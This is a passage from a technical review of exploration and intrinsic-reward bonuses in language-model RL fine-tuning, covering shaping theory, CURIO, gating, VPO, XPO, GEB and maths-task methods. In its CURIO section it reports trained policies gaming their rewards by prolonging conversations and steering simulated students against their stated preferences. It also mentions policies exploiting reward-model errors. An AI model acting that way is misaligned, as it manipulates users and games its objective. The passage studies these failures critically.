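Even a good potential helps only temporarily. With γ = 1, the added rewards from position t onwards sum to −Φ(s_t), whichever token the policy writes next. A critic that had learned this sum would subtract it, cancelling the effect of shaping. Shaping therefore matters while the critic is still inaccurate, when a good potential gives early information about which partial answers are promising. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result for algorithms that learn Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from each action. A learner that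 starts with Q-values based on the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. The potential thus works as a first guess about which states are valuable, which later experience can correct.

### Why curiosity bonuses don't qualify

A fixed bonus for each token automatically passes half of the test. The state of a text includes all earlier tokens, so the running total of the bonuses is a score of the state, and each bonus is the change in that score. The bonus fails the other half because finished answers end with different totals.

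Curiosity bonuses usually aren't fixed either. The forward model keeps training and visit counts keep growing, so the same text gets different bonuses at different times. In the original theorem, the potential depends only on the state. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the proof to potentials that depend on a wider set of variables, including trained networks.

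They also give a method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), for converting an intrinsic reward into a form that doesn't change which policy is best. The agent collects its bonuses as usual, then loses their total at the last step of the episode. An answer whose tokens had earned 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1 would lose 1.2 at the end, for a total bonus of zero. In two small grid environments, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, PBIM kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training. A follow-up, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), describes a more general family of conversions and proves that the family includes every potential-based method that preserves the optimum. The paper claims that an agent cannot "hack" such a reward once it has converged to an optimal policy, but this doesn't protect an agent that hasn't converged.

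*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that PBIM requires a bonus not to depend on the agent's later actions. Curiosity-driven RLHF can be read as whitening bonuses within a single answer, which breaks this rule because the subtracted mean includes the bonuses for later tokens. The whitened bonuses in each answer sum to zero, as they do with PBIM, but the policy can still gain from unusual tokens near the end.

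The final subtraction is also hard to learn from in a long answer. If the weight on later prediction errors shrinks by 5% per token, an error 100 tokens away has a weight of about 0.6%. The bonus for an early token affects the policy's training signal immediately, but the matching loss affects it mainly through the critic, which has to predict that loss. The bonus can therefore influence the policy for a long time before the guarantee applies.

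### Rewarding a model for learning about its user

Wan and colleagues brought potential-based shaping to language models with CURIO, their method for conversations with an unfamiliar user. After each turn, a separate user model reads the conversation and gives a probability b_t(u) to each possible type of user, u. The policy receives an intrinsic reward when these beliefs improve, and an extrinsic reward at the end of the conversation. The total for a turn is

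r_t = α_ext R_t + α_int I_t − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

so α_int/α_ext corresponds to η. They tried six intrinsic rewards. In the formulas below, u* is the user's true type, K is the number of types, and H is the entropy of the beliefs.

| Name | Reward for a turn |
|---|---|
| DiffAcc | γb_{t+1}(u*) − b_t(u*) |
| DiffLogAcc | γ log b_{t+1}(u*) − log b_t(u*) |
| DiffEnt | H(b_t) − γH(b_{t+1}) |
| Acc | b_{t+1}(u*) − 1/K |
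| Ent | log K − H(b_{t+1}) |
| InfoGain | KL(b_{t+1} ‖ b_t) |

Wan and colleagues describe the first three as potential-based and say that the other three can't guarantee an unchanged optimum.

The policy and the simulated user were both copies of Gemma-2B, and the user model was a prompted Gemma-7B. In the first task, the policy played a health adviser recommending one of eight exercise strategies. The team generated 1,000 users with 20 attributes each, five of them relevant, and kept 200 for evaluation. Fixed rules determined the right strategy. For example, an uninjured introvert who likes the outdoors should go jogging or hiking. The extrinsic reward was an automatic check of the recommendation, not a learned preference reward.

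The fine-tuned starting model recommended the right strategy 54% of the time. Multi-turn RLHF, the baseline with no intrinsic reward, raised this to 68.5%. Adding an intrinsic reward raised it further, to 87.5% with DiffAcc, 86% with DiffLogAcc, 84% with either DiffEnt or Acc, and 82% with Ent. The gains over the baseline are much larger than the sampling error from 200 conversations, but the differences between the five rewards are not. The policy trained with CURIO learned to ask whether the user was introverted, while the baseline asked about names and hobbies, which don't affect the strategy.

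Some of this gain may not come from curiosity. The user model's instructions directed it to the traits that determine the strategy, and the accuracy rewards use the correct strategy at every turn. The baseline got this information only through the final check. The accuracy rewards are closer to a correctness check than to the novelty bonuses of curiosity-driven RLHF. However, DiffEnt and Ent also did much better than the baseline, and they do not use the correct strategy.

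The second task did use a learned preference reward. The policy taught a topic to a simulated student who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. The reward model scored the conversation without being given the student's preference. Gemini compared conversations from two policies, once for how well they suited the student and once for overall quality. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each CURIO policy beat the baseline.

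| Intrinsic reward | Suited to the student | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAcc | 57 | 28 |
| DiffLogAcc | 76 | 54 |
| DiffEnt | 48 | 35 |
| Acc | 92 | 13 |
| Ent | 44 or 50 | 27 |
| InfoGain | 7 | 1 |

Ent has two figures because the paper's two entries for it against the baseline add up to more than 100%. Only DiffLogAcc beat the baseline on both measures, and its lead in quality is small. The paper's percentages are consistent with 316 comparisons, and 316 fair coin flips would produce at least 54% heads about one time in sixteen.

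The difference form matters because Acc keeps rewarding further turns after the user model is certain of the student's type. It gives 0.5 for each one, or 4.5 after applying the intrinsic weight of 9 that Wan and colleagues used, and the policy learned to prolong the conversation. DiffAcc rewards only improvement. Once the user model is certain, it gives −0.05 per turn before weighting, because γ was 0.95.

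Yet the formulas for the three difference rewards don't meet the condition on the final state. Summed over a conversation of T turns, DiffAcc gives

γ^T b_T(u*) − b_0(u*)

The theorem that Wan and colleagues cite covers rewards summed over unlimited time, where γ^T shrinks to zero. Their conversations lasted at most six turns in one task and ten in the other, and 0.95^10 is still 0.60. Their formulas do not set the final potential to zero, so unless their code does, the policy earns a bonus for how accurate the user model is at the end. In the teaching task, raising the user model's final probability from 0.5 to 1 adds as much reward as about 4.3 reward-model points on the last turn.

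So none of the three is truly potential-based as written. The paper also describes two ways of passing credit between turns. Its equations apply generalised advantage estimation to the total reward, but its engineering notes describe applying it to the final extrinsic reward and adding the intrinsic rewards afterwards. In the second case, a turn gets credit for its own change in belief but doesn't receive the later terms that would cancel that credit.

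The results also suggest that the objective changed. DiffEnt rewards the classifier's certainty about the student's type, even when the classifier is wrong. The policy trained with it beat the baseline 96% of the time with one type of student and never with the other. Wan and colleagues attribute this to "controlling behavior", in which the teacher steers the conversation towards one type to make the classifier certain. Their example is a teacher who insists on hands-on activities after the student has asked for stories. A true shaping reward would have given the same total to every conversation with the same opening, so a fully trained policy would have had no incentive to steer the conversation this way.

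The same reasoning applies to personalisation, the improvement Wan and colleagues wanted. If the reward model has no information about the student's preference, the policy gains little reward by adapting to it, and Wan and colleagues say that optimising such a reward model hurts personalisation. If the intrinsic reward had left the optimum unchanged, its benefit in this task should have disappeared with enough training. The better personalisation therefore came either from changing the objective or from stopping before the policy reached the optimum. Neither task involved real users, so the effect on people who can notice and object to such steering is unknown.

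### Limiting what the bonus can do

Some methods let the bonus affect the final policy but limit the harm it can do. The table shows the probabilities of answers A, B and C under four of these methods, with β = 0.5 and η = 1, if training found each method's optimum.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Bonus only when R is at least 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
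| Average R of at least 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| η lowered to 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Quality × diversity | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Gating pays the bonus only to answers whose extrinsic reward passes a threshold. Liu and colleagues use this form for a reward r_k that depends on a more important reward r_l:

r_k counts in full if r_l ≥ t, and is 0 otherwise

Their length reward used this kind of gate, since it applied only to correct answers. It improved the more important objective more than raising that objective's weight did. ExTra uses a similar gate on tasks with checkable answers.

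Gating guarantees that an answer below the threshold gains nothing from being novel. Above the threshold, the bonus can still reverse the order of two answers if the preference reward is graded, as it does for A and B. Liu and colleagues write that gating forces the model to maximise the more important reward first. That is true of a yes-or-no reward, where passing the threshold earns the maximum reward, but with a graded reward the policy only has to pass the threshold.

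This guarantee also needs a bonus that is never negative. An average log-probability is always zero or less, so if answers that fail the gate get zero, their bonus is at least as large as that of answers that pass. The threshold is also hard to set, since only differences between preference rewards are meaningful and a score of 0.5 may be good on one prompt and poor on another. A developer could set it for each prompt from a reference answer, as Wang and colleagues did for their transformation. A hard gate also makes small errors in the reward model matter more. If two answers each have I = 3 and score 0.49 and 0.51, with the threshold between them, only the second gets the bonus, and its odds relative to the first rise by a factor of about 400.

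*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) instead maximises the sum of the two rewards only among policies whose extrinsic return is as high as possible. The intrinsic reward then affects only the choice between policies that are equally good at the task. Since nobody knows the best possible return in advance, the method turns this constraint into a min-max problem, in which a multiplier adjusts the weight of the extrinsic reward during training.

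A strict constraint suits a game score better than a learned preference reward. For a single prompt, the policy with the highest average R always gives the top-scoring answer, which leaves no variety unless answers tie. It would also push the policy to the extreme of the reward model's scores, where that model's errors matter most. A floor on the average is more practical, and this is the version in the table. With a multiplier λ, the best policy becomes proportional to

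π_ref exp(((1 + λ)R + ηI)/β)

In the example, a floor of 0.95 requires λ to be about 1.4, so the constraint amounts to raising the weight on R automatically. Unlike a gate, the constraint applies only to the average, so a policy could meet the floor while giving a few very bad answers.

Lowering η to zero restores the original objective for the last part of training, but doesn't guarantee that training reaches the policy that is optimal under it. If the bonus has made a good answer so rare that the policy never samples it, removing the bonus won't bring the answer back. If training does recover the original optimum, the policy loses any variety that depended on the bonus.

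*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* presents a method called DARLING, which multiplies quality by diversity. An answer with zero quality earns nothing, however unusual it is, and extra diversity is worth more in a good answer than in a poor one. But a preference reward has no natural zero, so a developer has to give the scores a meaningful one before multiplying them. Adding a constant to every score can change which answer has the highest product, though not which has the highest sum.

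For the table, quality is the sigmoid σ(R) and diversity is 1 + I. This gives products of 0.73, 1.07 and 1.08, so C narrowly has the highest reward. Its probability is much lower than under the plain sum, because the gaps between the products are small and the reference model assigns higher probability to the others. Multiplication reduces how much reward bad answers gain from novelty, but a sufficiently unusual bad answer can still win.

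### When a different optimum is the aim

Preserving the optimum under R makes sense when the bonus is only meant to help the policy find good answers. If the goal is a model that gives varied answers, the optimum has to change. In the earlier example from Slocum and colleagues, standard training turns an 80/20 preference into odds of about a million to one, and potential-based shaping would leave those odds unchanged. A developer who wants more variety has to decide how much preference reward to give up for it.

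A fixed bonus is a poor way to reward variety, because it favours particular answers rather than a mixture. In the first example, the policy spreads its probability across the answers at η = 1 (0.30, 0.33 and 0.37), but at η = 2 it gives answer C 99% of the time, so the bonus has replaced one favourite answer with another. To reward variety, the bonus for an answer must fall as the policy gives that answer more often. Bonuses based on entropy, visit counts or comparisons with other answers to the same prompt have this property.

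Changing the objective doesn't have to reduce measured quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that models trained with its method, DARLING, had higher win rates than models trained with ordinary GRPO on two tests of answer quality, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. Their answers were also more varied in wording and meaning. Both results held for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The advantage also held across different sampling temperatures, so GRPO could not match it just by sampling more randomly. One possible explanation is that the policy with the highest reward-model score isn't the one the tests' judges like best, in which case moving away from that policy can improve the answers.

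## What if the bonus rewards uncertainty about human preferences?

The methods described so far keep the reward model fixed, so a bonus can only change which answers the policy gives. If people keep comparing answers during training, a bonus can also affect which answers they compare, and therefore what the reward model learns. This is the reason for rewarding answers whose preference reward is uncertain.

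### Collecting comparisons during training

Offline preference learning uses a fixed set of comparisons, while online preference learning adds to the set in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes pairs of answers, a person or another model picks the better answer in each pair, and the developer refits the reward model and uses it to train the policy again.

Many online methods skip the separate reward model. The formula for the best policy also works in reverse, so a policy implies the scores for which it would be optimal, up to a constant for each prompt:

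R(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Online DPO repeats the fit as new comparisons arrive.

Without a bonus, unusual answers come only from the policy's own randomness. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this randomness can fail to find the better answer even when a prompt has only two possible answers. If the reference model almost never gives the better answer, the policy may never write it, so nobody can prefer it. For some reference models, online DPO has a fixed chance of staying at least 1/8 of a reward point below the optimum for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

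The KL penalty doesn't rule out the better answer in such cases. With β = 0.01, a one-point reward advantage multiplies an answer's odds by e^100. The best policy could therefore give that answer almost every time, even if the reference model gave it once in a billion attempts.

### A well-known answer and a little-known one

Suppose raters have compared answer A with a standard answer 100 times and preferred A 60 times. They have compared answer B with the same standard answer only twice, and preferred B once. If the standard answer scores 0, the Bradley-Terry estimates are 0.41 for A and 0 for B. The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in these estimates, are roughly 0.20 and 1.41.

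A policy that maximises the estimates chooses A and learns little more about B. The principle of optimism is to act as if uncertain options were as good as the evidence plausibly allows. Adding one standard error to each estimate gives A a total of 0.61 and B a total of 1.41, so the policy tries B. Xie and colleagues explain that this is useful either way, because the policy earns a high reward if B is good and the comparisons correct the estimate if it isn't.

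Suppose raters go on to prefer B in 30 of 100 comparisons. B's estimated score falls to −0.85 and its standard error to 0.22, so its optimistic total is −0.63 and the policy returns to A. Unlike a whitened curiosity bonus, this bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates. It also differs from a novelty bonus, because an answer can be very unusual and still have a well-known score. For example, a reward model trained on many comparisons in which gibberish lost has little uncertainty about new gibberish.

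### Adding optimism to the reward or to the fit

The most direct method adds the uncertainty to the estimated reward, giving R + ηI. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method of this kind. The method searches a set of reward functions for two that nearly agree on the past comparisons but disagree strongly about a new pair of answers. The bonus increases with the size of this disagreement relative to the disagreement on past data, up to a cap of 1. Finding the two functions is a hard optimisation problem that the method has to solve in every round.

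Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid that calculation by changing how the reward model is fitted. Their method, VPO, chooses the reward function r that minimises

−Σ log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) − α J*(r)

The sum is the usual Bradley-Terry loss over the comparisons, where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ is the sigmoid function. J*(r) is the highest value any policy could reach, after subtracting the KL penalty, if r were the true reward. The weight α controls how strongly the fit favours reward functions under which some policy does very well.

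VPO needs no separate estimate of uncertainty because the comparisons already resist changes to well-tested scores. To see this in the example, replace J* with a simpler term that pushes the scores of A and B upwards with equal force, and set the combined weight to 0.5. Minimising the loss then gives each answer a fitted win rate of

observed win rate + 0.5 / number of comparisons

A's win rate rises from 60% to 60.5%, and B's rises from 50% to 75%. Their scores become 0.43 and 1.10, so B overtakes A without anyone calculating a standard error.

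The real term pushes some scores more than others, because the derivative of J* with respect to an answer's score is the probability that the best policy for r gives that answer. Ordinary gradient training would therefore barely move the score of an extremely rare answer, even if the lowest possible loss requires a much higher score. The theoretical guarantees assume that training finds this lowest loss. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their similar objective is non-convex, so it can have several low points, and they expect it to become harder to optimise as β shrinks.

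VPO also needs a rule to fix the constant in the reward. Adding 5 to every score would raise J* by 5 without changing any predicted comparison, so the loss could fall forever while the policy stayed the same. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the average reward to be zero over answers from a fixed calibration policy, π_cal. With this rule, they can replace the reward model with the policy, as DPO does, and the loss becomes

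DPO loss + αβ E[log π(y)], with y drawn from π_cal

Minimising the new term lowers the probability of answers typical of π_cal, which leaves more probability for other answers. The comparisons then determine which of those are good.

Xie and colleagues' exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) has nearly the same loss. In each round, the current policy writes one answer and the reference model writes the other, and the extra term lowers the probability of the reference model's answers. XPO is a one-line change to online DPO. Zhang and colleagues proposed self-exploring language models (SELM) at about the same time, and their method also ends up lowering the probability of the reference model's answers.

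### Do these bonuses favour the familiar?

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) claims that the theory behind these bonuses fails. According to its abstract, the bonuses push exploration towards answers that are already likely under the reference model, both with KL penalties and with a wider family of penalties.

Their proof for the ordinary KL penalty shows a weaker result, that the bonus has no effect. They write the reward as β log(π/π_ref), which sets the free constant so that J* equals zero for every policy. But VPO's calibration rule sets the constant differently, and J* then does depend on the policy. The proof therefore applies to the bonus without a calibration rule, not to VPO as Cen and colleagues define it.

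Li and colleagues also object that, in practice, VPO replaces π_cal with rejected answers, whose average reward isn't zero. This objection is weak by itself, because adding a suitable constant to the rewards can make the average zero for any set of answers. A better objection is that the theory requires π_cal to be fixed in advance, whereas the rejected answers depend on the policy and the judge.

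The claim does hold for some other penalties. One is forward KL, which takes the average over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's. The bonus then becomes

E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))], with y drawn from π_ref

This is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is highest when the policy equals the reference model, so maximising the bonus pulls the policy back to where it started. A penalty based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two probability distributions differ, has the same problem.

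Li and colleagues compared training with this uncorrected bonus to training without a bonus. With the Hellinger penalty, the bonus lowered win rates against the starting model by 1.2 points for Mistral-Instruct and 2.9 for Llama-3-8B. With forward KL, it lowered Mistral's win rate by 3.6 points but raised Llama's by 0.6. With ordinary KL, results were identical with and without the bonus, as expected from the algebra.

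Their correction, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), rewards the policy for assigning low probability to answers from the reference model. With ordinary KL, the bonus can be, for example, E[−π(y)] or E[1/π(y)], averaged over y from π_ref. In the first version, the downward push on an answer is proportional to π_ref(y), so an answer with a reference probability of 0.6 gets 600 times the push of one with 0.001. Rare answers gain because probabilities must add up to 1. Li and colleagues show that the losses SELM, XPO and VPO actually use are special cases of GEB, and accept that they work.

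GEB therefore treats rarity under the reference model as a stand-in for uncertainty about preferences. The two can differ. For example, gibberish is rare even when the reward model has already learned to reject it. In practice, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected answers, so that it doesn't make preferred answers less likely. DPO already tends to lower the probability of rejected answers relative to preferred ones, so some of the benefit may come from lowering it further rather than from exploration.

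### How much the bonuses helped

The table shows win rates against the starting model in Li and colleagues' experiments, after three rounds of training with the ordinary KL penalty. The GEB row gives the range over three versions of the bonus.

| Method | Mistral-Instruct, % | Llama-3-8B, % |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, no bonus | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
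| GEB | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

GEB did best overall, while each of the earlier bonuses did worse than no bonus on at least one model. VPO gained only 0.2 points on Mistral, and XPO and SELM swapped ranks between models. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judged the answers, Llama-3-8B scored 25.7 without a bonus and 28.3, 26.1 and 24.9 with the three versions of GEB. Variety hardly changed, with the share of distinct two-word sequences at 0.270 without a bonus and between 0.269 and 0.274 with GEB.

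The gains are within the range that repeated training could produce by chance. Xie and colleagues warn that changing only the random seed can shift win rates on chat benchmarks by 3 or 4 points, and their own gains with Llama-3-8B are smaller than that. After three rounds, XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for DPO without the bonus. With a different model, which has 7 billion parameters, VPO's best AlpacaEval score was 22.5, compared with 22.2 for DPO. VPO reached its best score in the first round and DPO in the third, which might mean that VPO needed fewer comparisons, but VPO's score then fell slightly.

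GEB helped more when good answers were rare. Li and colleagues removed maths problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, leaving about 12,000. They trained the model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, then counted a test problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was right. On OlympiadBench, the model solved 57.8% of problems when trained with DPO and 64.6% to 65.8% when trained with GEB. On AIME 2025, it solved 23.2% with DPO and 28.2% to 29.5% with GEB. This fits the two-answer example, in which passive sampling fails because the reference model rarely gives the better answer.

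### Comparing good answers with good answers

How much we learn from a comparison also depends on which answers are paired. Suppose two good answers score 8 and 9, and a poor answer scores 0. The good answers beat the poor one 99.97% and 99.99% of the time, so raters would need thousands of these comparisons to tell which is better. When the two good answers are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time.

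This is why earlier guarantees for online preference learning get exponentially worse as the range of possible rewards grows. In XPO's bound, with everything else fixed, widening the range by one point multiplies the required number of comparisons by at least e^4, or about 55. SE-POPO, the method introduced in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), makes two changes to avoid this. It replaces J* in the fitting loss with the policy's predicted win rate against an opponent policy, and it periodically replaces the opponent with the latest trained policy so that the comparisons stay informative as the answers improve.

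Both changes are needed. Chen and colleagues prove that if an answer scores no more than one point above the opponent's answer, its shortfall in reward is at most 20 × R_max times its shortfall in win rate, where R_max is the width of the reward range. A weak opponent would soon break this condition. They conclude that the number of comparisons grows only polynomially with R_max, assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that rewards are bounded. They also report better results than methods with and without exploration bonuses.

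Wu and colleagues study how quickly online learning can improve under many penalties for drifting from the reference model. With the explicit bonus described earlier, the total shortfall over T rounds grows in proportion to log T, so ten times as many rounds add only a fixed amount. VPO's guarantee is weaker, with a total that grows roughly as √T. The logarithmic result assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the reference model gives every possible answer some probability. It also assumes that the true reward function belongs to a known, finite set, which nobody can check for human preferences.

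Their second method samples answers whose probabilities under the best policy would change most if the estimated reward were slightly wrong, which avoids calculating uncertainty. In simulations with ten possible answers and a linear reward, this method did better than the explicit bonus. Sampling from the current policy without any bonus was also competitive, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the randomness that the penalty preserves. That randomness may be enough to try all ten answers, but a language model has far too many possible answers to try them all.

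### Subtracting uncertainty instead

Other researchers subtract uncertainty from the reward to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. An early method was to train several reward models (an ensemble), average their scores, and subtract some multiple of the spread, so that an answer loses reward when the models disagree about it. The main weakness is that models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistake. The spread is then small, so the penalty does little to correct the mistake.

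VPO can do the same without an ensemble by reversing the sign of its extra term. The fit then favours reward functions under which no policy does very well. With the simplified term from the earlier example, A's fitted win rate falls only from 60% to 59.5%, but B's falls from 50% to 25%. Cen and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the best one in the worst case, where the true reward is the least favourable function that still fits the comparisons reasonably well.

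In the DPO form of the loss, the reversed term raises the probability of answers from π_cal. If a developer uses the dataset's preferred answers for π_cal, the term is the same as supervised fine-tuning on them. Some developers already add such a term to DPO, and this result gives a reason for doing so.

Cen and colleagues tested the pessimistic version on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by pairing each correct answer with the wrong ones. DPO's accuracy dropped considerably after 1,000 training steps and kept falling, while VPO's stayed steady. This is evidence that pessimism helps with a fixed dataset, though the preferences came from an answer key rather than people.

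A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model can have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues (2025), as described by Wu and colleagues, add a chi-squared term, based on the squared change in an answer's relative probability, to the KL penalty. Suppose one answer is equally likely under the best policy and the reference model, and a second answer scores 10β higher. Under the KL penalty alone, the best policy makes the second answer about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model does. With the chi-squared term, the second answer becomes only about 5 times as likely. A large error in the reward model therefore does much less damage, but an excellent answer that the reference model rarely gives also gains much less probability.

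### Choosing the sign

The right sign for the bonus depends on whether anyone will check the policy's new answers. Suppose the true score of answer B, estimated at 0 with a standard error of 1.41, is −0.85. If new comparisons follow, the bonus leads the policy to give some poor answers during training, then disappears as the estimate improves. If the reward model is frozen, the optimistic totals stay at 1.41 for B and 0.61 for A, so the mistake is never corrected. With β = 0.1, training on these totals multiplies B's odds relative to A by about 3,000.

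Subtracting the standard error gives totals of 0.20 for A and −1.41 for B. Subtraction is the safer choice with a frozen reward model, but in online training the same penalty could prevent training from ever revealing that B was good.

Most real training falls between these cases, because developers collect comparisons in a few large batches. A bonus makes sense before each batch except the last. The final policy gets no further correction, so it should be trained without the bonus, or with a penalty. XPO partly follows this approach, since it returns the policy from the run that scores best on the objective without the bonus.

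New comparisons also have to come from a judge that is more reliable than the current reward model. In the language-model experiments with VPO, XPO and GEB, another model judged the answers. If that judge wrongly prefers some unusual kind of answer, an optimistic policy will find such answers sooner, and every new comparison will confirm the error.

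## What do tasks with checkable answers show?

When a program can check answers, researchers can measure how an intrinsic reward affects real performance. On maths problems with known solutions, for example, they can see whether accuracy rises. In preference training, by contrast, a higher score may reflect better answers or only the policy exploiting errors in the reward model.

These results don't automatically carry over to preference rewards. A checker usually gives 1 or 0, which provides an obvious threshold for gating, while a graded preference reward has no obvious threshold. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, GRPO gets no learning signal from the checker, and a novelty bonus can supply one. This problem seldom arises with a reward model because its scores rarely tie. Many requests, such as those for advice or a story, also have no single right answer. Most checkers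 compare only the final answer, so they accept bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one.

### What counts as a new solution?

Dai and colleagues began their work on CDE by converting each solution's embedding into a short code and counting how often each code appeared. Most solutions had the same code or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished between them.

Dai and colleagues use two signals, the surprisal of the policy's own answers and a signal from PPO's critic. They give the critic several output heads that share one network. Each head trains on a different resample of the answers and predicts the final reward, and the policy earns a bonus where their predictions differ. They prove that this disagreement matches a pseudo-count bonus in environments with a simple linear structure, which text generation is unlikely to have. On AIME, they report a gain of about 3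 percentage points over ordinary GRPO and PPO.

Other evidence for surprisal is weaker. In *SuS*, Kashirskiy and Makarov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Training with a perplexity bonus gave exactly the same accuracy as the baseline.

*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapts random network distillation in a method called IMAGINE. Applying it at every token worked badly because it rewarded length. For example, five answers of 253 to 701 tokens give the predictor 2,434 partial texts to learn from. All five answers supply short texts, but only the longest supplies texts of over 549 tokens, so long texts stay unfamiliar and earn the policy a bonus. IMAGINE instead feeds each complete answer to the predictor once. Answers still grew longer in training than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign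 of more complex reasoning, but it could also be a remnant of the same bias if long answers are rarer.

With Qwen2.5-3B, IMAGINE raised accuracy on GSM8K from 80.8% under GRPO to 82.5%. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 71.3%. These are averages over five runs, and the spread was about 1 point on GSM8K and 2 on Countdown. The gains with PPO were similar, at 1.2 and 4.0 points.

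*Count Counts* (2025) presents MERCI, a count-based method that uses a Coin Flip Network. The network learns to predict random labels of +1 or −1, drawn afresh each time a text appears. Its best prediction is the average of the labels so far. After N appearances, the expected square of that average is 1/N, so the count can be estimated from the network's output without storing any texts. The paper reports better results than the baseline on maths, and also tests the method on writing database queries. In its ablations, the method depended on filtering the bonuses and on normalising the uncertainty estimate over a whole answer.

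Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) give the best comparison of novelty signals in *ExTra*, where they tested three in one training setup. Their default signal measures the distance between a solution's embedding and that of the nearest correct solution to the same problem, among the other answers in the group and the six most recent correct ones. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 250 steps and averaged its scores over six maths tests. In the table, "one attempt" is the accuracy of a single answer, and "16 attempts" is the share of problems that at least one of 16 answers solves. Regeneration is a separate mechanism that restarts failed attempts partway through.

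| Training | One attempt, % | 16 attempts, % |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 66.4 |
| Embedding novelty only | 51.1 | 70.6 |
| Regeneration only | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| Regeneration + surprisal | 49.4 | 67.9 |
| Regeneration + new four-word sequences | 51.0 | 68.2 |
| Regeneration + embedding novelty (ExTra) | 52.0 | 73.2 |

Surprisal helped least. Embeddings were one point better than word sequences on a single attempt, but five points better over 16 attempts. This fits the idea that new wording often just rephrases an old method. Embeddings were also the slowest, adding about 200 seconds to each training step, compared with 37 for word sequences.

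Embeddings worked here but failed for Dai and colleagues. A likely reason is that their codes divided all solutions into a few cells, which threw away small differences. ExTra keeps the exact distance and compares only solutions to the same problem.

### Paying for right answers or wrong ones

ExTra gives its novelty bonus only to correct answers. IMAGINE gives its bonus only to incorrect answers. Both beat GRPO.

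The two rules suit different situations. ExTra's bonus rewards a second method on problems that the policy can already solve. Hu and colleagues want to avoid teaching the policy to fail in varied ways. Gao and colleagues want to push the policy away from familiar mistakes on problems it can't yet solve, and they argue that a bonus for correct answers makes training less stable.

IMAGINE's rule risks reinforcing wrong answers because they are unusual. Suppose one of five answers is correct. GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of +2 and each wrong answer −0.5. A bonus above 0.5 makes a wrong answer's advantage positive, so training makes a known mistake more likely. The effect weakens as the policy improves, since fewer answers are wrong. It is strongest on hard problems, where wrong answers receive the smallest penalties.

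CDE can follow either rule. It adds the surprisal bonus B to the checker's reward r under a cap:

r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap and ω is a weight that usually shrinks during training. If a wrong answer earns r = 0, the cap is zero and only correct answers get a bonus. If a wrong answer earns −1, unusual mistakes get a bonus too, so a confident mistake loses more than a hesitant one. With ω = 1 and κ = 4, correct answers then total between 1 and 1.25 and wrong ones between −1 and −0.75, so the bonus can never lift a wrong answer above a correct one.

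ExTra needs regeneration because its gate leaves it with no signal when every answer in a group is wrong. It picks the opening steps from the failed attempts that the policy wrote with the lowest average entropy, then has the policy continue from there. Hu and colleagues tested this choice on 600 partial solutions to 22 problems. Average entropy was the best of 21 predictors of eventual success, but its correlation with success was only −0.23. Regeneration alone slightly reduced the number of problems solved in 16 attempts, probably because it kept returning to similar openings.

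Hu and colleagues defend the gate by argument and don't test ExTra without it, so its contribution is unknown. Their test of the bonus's weight does show that gating has limits:

| Weight on novelty | One attempt, % | 16 attempts, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| 0.5 | 48.2 | 68.2 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 73.2 |
| 5 | 41.6 | 60.9 |

At a weight of 5, accuracy fell well below that of plain GRPO, even though no wrong answer earned a bonus. A large enough bonus can presumably shift the policy from reliable methods to unusual ones that produce correct answers less often.

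As another side effect of the gate, a correct solution with no other correct solution to compare against gets the maximum bonus of 1. If it is the only success in a group of six, its advantage rises from 2.24 to 3.24. Some of ExTra's gain may therefore come from reinforcing lone successes more strongly rather than from rewarding variety.

### Adding the bonus after normalisation

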